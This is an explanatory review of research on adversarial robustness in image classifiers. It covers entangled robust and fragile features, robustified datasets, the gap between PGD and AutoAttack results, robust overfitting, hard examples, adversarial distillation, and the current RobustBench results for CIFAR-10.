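A network can discard fragile features and keep robust ones only if it can separate them. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that the two are often entangled. A robust feature might respond to the whole shape of a dog, and a fragile one to the texture of its nose. Both depend on the dog being there, but an attacker can alter the texture much more easily. Other fragile features might respond to quirks of the dataset unrelated to the animal in the image.

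To test for entanglement, they trained networks on relabelled adversarial images, from which the networks should learn mainly fragile features. They then tested these networks on robustified images, where only robust features should indicate the class. If the two kinds of features were not entangled, the networks should do no better than chance.

| CIFAR-10 network (ResNet-50) | Original test images | Robustified test images |
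|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% | 56.3–79.9% |
| Relabelled images, random targets | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% |
| Relabelled images, fixed targets | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% |

The ranges cover test sets built from four networks, which had trained against L2 budgets between 1/16 and 1.

Leaked robust features could explain the scores with random targets, but not those with fixed targets. The fixed-target scores are only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing, but the same test on ImageNet photographs in nine classes gave 21.8–24.4%, compared with about 11% from guessing. So there is some entanglement, though the test doesn't show how much of a standard network's fragility comes from it.

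The result also depends on the robustified images containing only robust features, and recent evidence suggests that they don't. When Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network on such images, it was much less robust than the network that had generated them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found that this gap arose because the new network used fragile features, not because of defects peculiar to that network. Attackers could change its features about as much as those of a standard network. The paper proposes that robust features contain useful non-robust ones, which remain when the rest of the image is removed.

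Together with Allen-Zhu and Li's results with frozen layers, this suggests that standard training can produce a fragile classifier from robust features. If so, adversarial training has to keep the network from using the easily altered parts of good features, which is closer to cleaning features than to discarding them. Deleting a fixed set of bad features would not remove the fragility permanently.

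Springer and colleagues' standard network also scored well above chance on every robustified test set, as did Li and Li's standard networks. Real standard networks therefore seem to learn much more of the robust features than the network in Li and Li's theory, where A stays close to its starting value.

### A measurement that would decide

None of these studies measured weights, features and robustness on the same network, which matters because reasonable measures can disagree. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compared three kinds of adversarial training on small MNIST networks. The kind that lost the least accuracy under the attack used in training also had the internal outputs that moved furthest when attacked. This is partly because the three attacks were not equally strong. At the same nominal budget, an undefended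 network lost 23.2 points of accuracy to one attack and 5.5 to another.

A decisive experiment would start with a standard network, continue training it adversarially, and keep both versions. Researchers would then train a single sparse autoencoder on the outputs of both versions to match features across them. Bereska and colleagues propose this shared autoencoder to find out whether networks add variants of old features or substitute new ones. Researchers would measure how well each matched feature predicts the class with and without an attack. They would then undo different parts of the weight change separately and run AutoAttack after each reversal.

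If adversarial training cleans features, a standard network and an adversarially trained one should have the same features, but those in the adversarially trained network should survive attacks better. Restoring a small component shared by many neurons should then be enough to make that network fragile again. If adversarial training discards features, the fragile ones should disappear and the others should stay about as robust as they were. If it replaces them, the adversarially trained network should depend on strong robust features that the standard network lacked or barely used.

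The answer may differ between layers, as the counts for ResNet-18 suggest, so the experiment would have to cover every layer. A shared autoencoder could also compare two networks that start from different random weights, whose individual neurons cannot be matched. It could therefore test Li and Li's theory in the setting they describe.

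## Are dominant robust features enough for a robust classifier?

In Li and Li's theory of adversarial training, a network has robustly learned a class only if its robust coefficient A is much larger than its non-robust coefficient B. This dominance is necessary for robustness in their model but not sufficient, because an attacker can add a little of another class's robust direction to every patch. Experiments on photographs also raise doubts about whether dominance is enough, and they test whether a network can come to rely on robust features without adversarial training.

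### The robustified dataset under stronger attacks

The obvious way to make robust features dominate without training against attacks is standard training on the robustified dataset, whose images should keep only the features that a robust network uses. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated Ilyas and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity attacks:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 3/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
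|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Standard, robustified images | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Standard, control images | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

The robustified images help a lot at a perturbation size of 3/255, but not at 8/255, where a network trained on control images (rebuilt with a standard network as the filter) does equally well.

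The attack used 100 steps of PGD towards a target class. An attack aimed at one class can fail where an attack aimed at another would succeed, so the 61.6% is probably too high. The 2.0% can hardly fall any further, so a stronger attack would narrow the gap but not close it.

These results are compatible with the original ones because the perturbations could be much larger. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of L2 length 1.74, while Ilyas and colleagues reported 21.85% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5. The result also varies between datasets. On photographs of house numbers, the network trained on robustified images kept 12.7% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 4.0% for a standard network and 63.2% for an adversarially trained one.

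#### When PGD gives a false sense of security

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, had already found that the choice of attack can completely change the result. They built a robustified CIFAR-10 from a network trained against L-infinity attacks, ran standard training on it with four architectures, and attacked the resulting networks at 8/255:

| Architecture | Clean accuracy | 20 steps of PGD | AutoAttack |
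|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% |
| AlexNet | 51.62% | 25.64% | 0.02% |
| VGG11 | 61.59% | 34.64% | 0.40% |
| ResNet20 | 66.29% | 7.35% | 0.00% |

PGD lowers the simple network's accuracy by only six points, but AutoAttack lowers it to zero. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the gap to the network's overconfidence, which Croce and Hein had already shown can make PGD fail. As training went on, the loss and its gradient almost vanished on correctly classified test images but grew on misclassified ones. In adversarial training, the loss fell on both groups.

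They ran into the same problem with a dataset of their own. Training an extremely wide network has an exact solution, so they could adjust the images by gradient descent until a network trained on them resisted attack. A simple convolutional network trained on the adjusted CIFAR-10 images had 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, even though its 67.03% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was more than twice that of an adversarially trained network of the same kind.

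Li and colleagues point out that these networks were trained without data augmentation, the random flips and crops that are standard in image training. To measure the effect, they trained on a robustified dataset made with an L2-robust network, with and without augmentation, and tested the results with AutoAttack. Augmentation raised robust accuracy from 8.24% to 19.49% at an L2 budget of 0.5, and from 4.27% to 12.37% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

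The 19.49% is close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with PGD, so a weak attack does not seem to explain their result at the budget they used. But the result doesn't extend to the larger budgets at which researchers usually compare defences.

#### Why robust features don't survive the transfer

Training on robustified images gave networks trained without labels very little robustness. Li and colleagues trained such networks on images made with an L-infinity-robust classifier, added a linear classifier, and tested them with AutoAttack at 4/255. Robust accuracy was 0.23% with contrastive learning and 2.73% with masked image modelling. Even a network trained with labels reached only 3.52% on this version of the dataset.

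They conclude that robust features alone may not be enough for robustness, and question whether such features exist in real datasets. Robust features do exist by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, because an adversarially trained network's score for a class is a function of the image that predicts the label and usually still does under attack. The difficulty is passing such a function on to another network through a set of images.

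*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* examined what the second network had learned from the robustified images by using it as the filter for another dataset. If that network had relied on robust features, the new images should have visibly resembled the classes in their labels. Instead, they mostly looked like the unrelated photographs from which the optimisation had started, as images made with a standard network do. The second network had apparently still relied on fragile features, even though its training images came from a robust network.

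This weakens the claim that removing non-robust features from data gives robustness. Rebuilding the images does improve robustness to very small perturbations, which supports the view that the data matter. But the images and labels don't determine which function a network learns, and standard training can produce a fragile function even when a robust one would also fit.

### Robust on the training images only

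Adversarial training penalises fragile functions directly, but only on the training images. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, while on the training images it keeps rising. Larger networks can fit the perturbed training images more completely. When Li and Li made a CIFAR-10 network ten times as wide, its robust accuracy on the training images rose from 64.19% to 99.57%. The gap between training and test accuracy stayed large at first and shrank gradually as the network grew.

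Their theory of robust overfitting uses patch images with no non-robust direction. In each image, one patch contains the true direction, with strength α for one class and −α for the other. The remaining patches contain random noise that differs from image to image. The training loss combines clean and perturbed images. The attacker can change only the strength of the true direction, up to a budget slightly smaller than α.

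Suppose that α is 10, the budget is 9 and the activation function is a cube. Training then goes through three phases:

1. The neurons align with the true direction, which clean images contain at full strength, until the network classifies those images confidently.
2. This alignment nearly stops. The remaining loss comes from the perturbed images, in which the true direction has a strength of only 1. Because of the cube, it contributes a thousandth as much to the score as in a clean image, so a score of 5 becomes 0.005. Its contribution to the weight updates is just as weak.
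3. The neurons gradually align with the noise in individual training images, which the attack leaves unchanged. Eventually the network recognises each perturbed training image by its noise.

Li and Li prove that the resulting network classifies almost all new clean images correctly but misclassifies about half or more of them under attack. New images contain different noise, so what the network memorised does not help. In a simulation with 20 training images, the network had 98.5% accuracy on clean test images. Its robust accuracy was 100% on the training images and 17.5% on new ones.

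This is compatible with the same researchers' theorem that adversarial training makes the robust direction dominate, because the theorem assumes a robust direction much stronger than the budget. Most of that direction then survives the attack, whereas here the attack removes nearly all of it. In the simulation, the attack can remove all of it, because α and the budget are both 10, so no classifier could have a robust accuracy above 50% on new images. The simulation therefore demonstrates memorisation, but it doesn't show that training missed a robust solution.

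The A-and-B criterion is also incomplete because it ignores the noise term in a neuron's weights. This model has no v, so A trivially dominates B, but the network still fails because memorising noise has made the noise term grow.

### Hard images

Real images vary in how much of a robust feature survives an attack, so some may be much harder to learn robustly than others. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training, then tracked the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest.

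In adversarial training, the network began to fit the hard images only after a scheduled cut in the learning rate at epoch 100. Robust accuracy on test images began to drop rapidly at the same point, while accuracy on the easy images hardly changed. After the cut, test accuracy fell only slightly with standard training and further with larger attack budgets.

A linear classifier shows why attacks affect hard images more. An image's influence on the weights during training is proportional to the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. This probability is 0.7% for an easy image with a score of 5 and 27% for a hard one with a score of 1. An attack that lowers both scores by 2 raises the probabilities to 4.7% and 73%, so the hard image now has a large influence on training while the easy one still has little.

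The timing alone doesn't prove that fitting hard images causes the drop, since a lower learning rate affects everything the network learns. Lee and colleagues therefore removed the hard images partway through training. This improved test accuracy in both kinds of training, and the gain was larger for robust accuracy after adversarial training. Removing images helped even though adversarial training usually benefits from more data.

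It's difficult to know in advance how many images to remove. Lee and colleagues instead keep all of them and soften their labels, more so for harder images, so that the network is no longer trained to assign all of the probability to the correct class. They report better robustness with several training methods and datasets.

### How a robust teacher can spoil a student

In adversarial distillation, a student network trains on perturbed images to match a robust teacher's probabilities instead of the original labels. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* compared many public robust networks as teachers and found that more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students, as measured by accuracy under AutoAttack.

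The paper's explanation concerns images that the student cannot learn robustly. In its patch model, most images contain a robust direction u, and a few contain a different robust direction v that the student has no way to represent. (Here v is robust, unlike the v in Li and Li's theory.) For an image with v, the student's output starts near 50% for each class. What happens next depends on the teacher:

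- If the teacher is also uncertain about the image, the student's answer already nearly matches and there is little left to learn from it.
- If the teacher is confident, the student has a large loss that it can reduce only by memorising the noise in that image.

The student learns u in both cases. With the uncertain teacher, the student's robust error on new images that contain u goes to zero. With the confident teacher, the error is at least about one half, because an attacker can add the memorised noise patterns to a new image and overpower u. Ordinary adversarial training has the same effect as a confident teacher, since its labels express complete certainty. The paper calls learning the robust feature "necessary but not sufficient" for robustness.

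In this theory, a handful of unlearnable images is enough to ruin the student. But the proof also requires each patch to have at least as many dimensions as the square of the number of training images. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that would be 2.5 billion dimensions, so the theorem can't apply directly to real photographs.

In experiments closer to practice, the researchers replaced up to 20% of the learnable CIFAR-10 training images with unlearnable ones, which all 60 of their ResNet-18 networks had misclassified. With ordinary adversarial training or a confident teacher, robust test accuracy fell as the share of unlearnable images rose. With an uncertain teacher, accuracy stayed stable, and the student never fitted all of its perturbed training images.

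They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods. Entropy measures a teacher's uncertainty. It is 0 for complete certainty and about 2.30 for an even guess among ten classes. The student results are averages over the five methods:

| | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Student's clean accuracy | 84.33% | 85.10% |
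| Student's robust accuracy under AutoAttack | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Fall in robust test accuracy from its peak | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |
| Gap between robust training and test accuracy | 53.20 points | 28.13 points |

The two teachers also differ in architecture and training, so this table can't isolate the effect of confidence. The wider comparison of public teachers supports the explanation, because students were more robust when their teachers had higher entropy on unlearnable images. The image-swapping experiment supports it more directly because it changes the number of unlearnable images.

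Larger networks have fewer unlearnable images, so these images are not simply bad data. A label that helps a large network can therefore force a small one to memorise.

### Starting with standard training

Starting robust training with a period of standard training can save time, even if standard training teaches a network to depend on fragile patterns. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 epochs of adversarial training with 20 epochs of standard training followed by 80 of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the mixed schedule raised clean accuracy from 70.16% to 72.97%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, from 36.23% to 36.21%. The mixed schedule took about 17% less time, because standard training doesn't generate attacks.

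Robust accuracy rose sharply within about five epochs of the switch. The best results came from spending 10% to 30% of the epochs on standard training. When standard training took up 60%, robust accuracy dropped by about five points. On CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits, the mixed schedule had slightly lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so its main advantages seem to be speed and clean accuracy.

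The order of events fits Li and Li's theory that adversarial training begins with a non-robust phase. If the network will learn the non-robust direction first anyway, it can do so through standard training, which doesn't require generating attacks. But the theory doesn't explain why robustness then appears so quickly. In the worked example, 104 steps of standard training raise A to 0.052, a value that adversarial training from scratch reaches after about 146 steps. By the simplified growth rules, the network would still need more than 1,200 steps of adversarial training before A became large. Starting with standard training therefore saves only about 40 steps out of 1,380, and a longer standard phase would waste time because A stops growing.

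Allen-Zhu and Li's theory of feature purification explains the rapid gain better. If standard training has already produced robust features with small fragile mixtures, adversarial training only has to remove the mixtures. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that adversarial training refines features the network already has. They don't prove this, because they assume that standard training brings clean and perturbed images closer together in the network's internal outputs.

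### The best robust accuracy so far

In July 2026, the most robust network in Bunzel's survey of the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255 had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images. Its robust accuracy is 1.57 points higher than that of the network by Bartoldson and colleagues, which some recent work still lists first. The average robust accuracy of the 98 networks on the list is 53.44%. The networks all date from 2018 to 2024, so the list doesn't show whether anyone has done better since.

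The leading network uses MeanSparse, a method applied after adversarial training that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features around their average values. Like the thresholds that make networks robust in the theories of feature averaging and feature purification, this stops an attacker from adding up many weak signals. The improvement suggests that adversarial training leaves some of those signals in place.

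An attacker can still change the network's answer on about a fifth of the images it classifies correctly. None of the theories predicts this figure, and researchers don't know how much of the remaining vulnerability comes from memorised training images and how much from combinations of weak signals. They also don't know why adjusting a network's weights against gradient-based attacks produces robustness that holds up under AutoAttack, while adjusting its training images against the same kind of attack does not.
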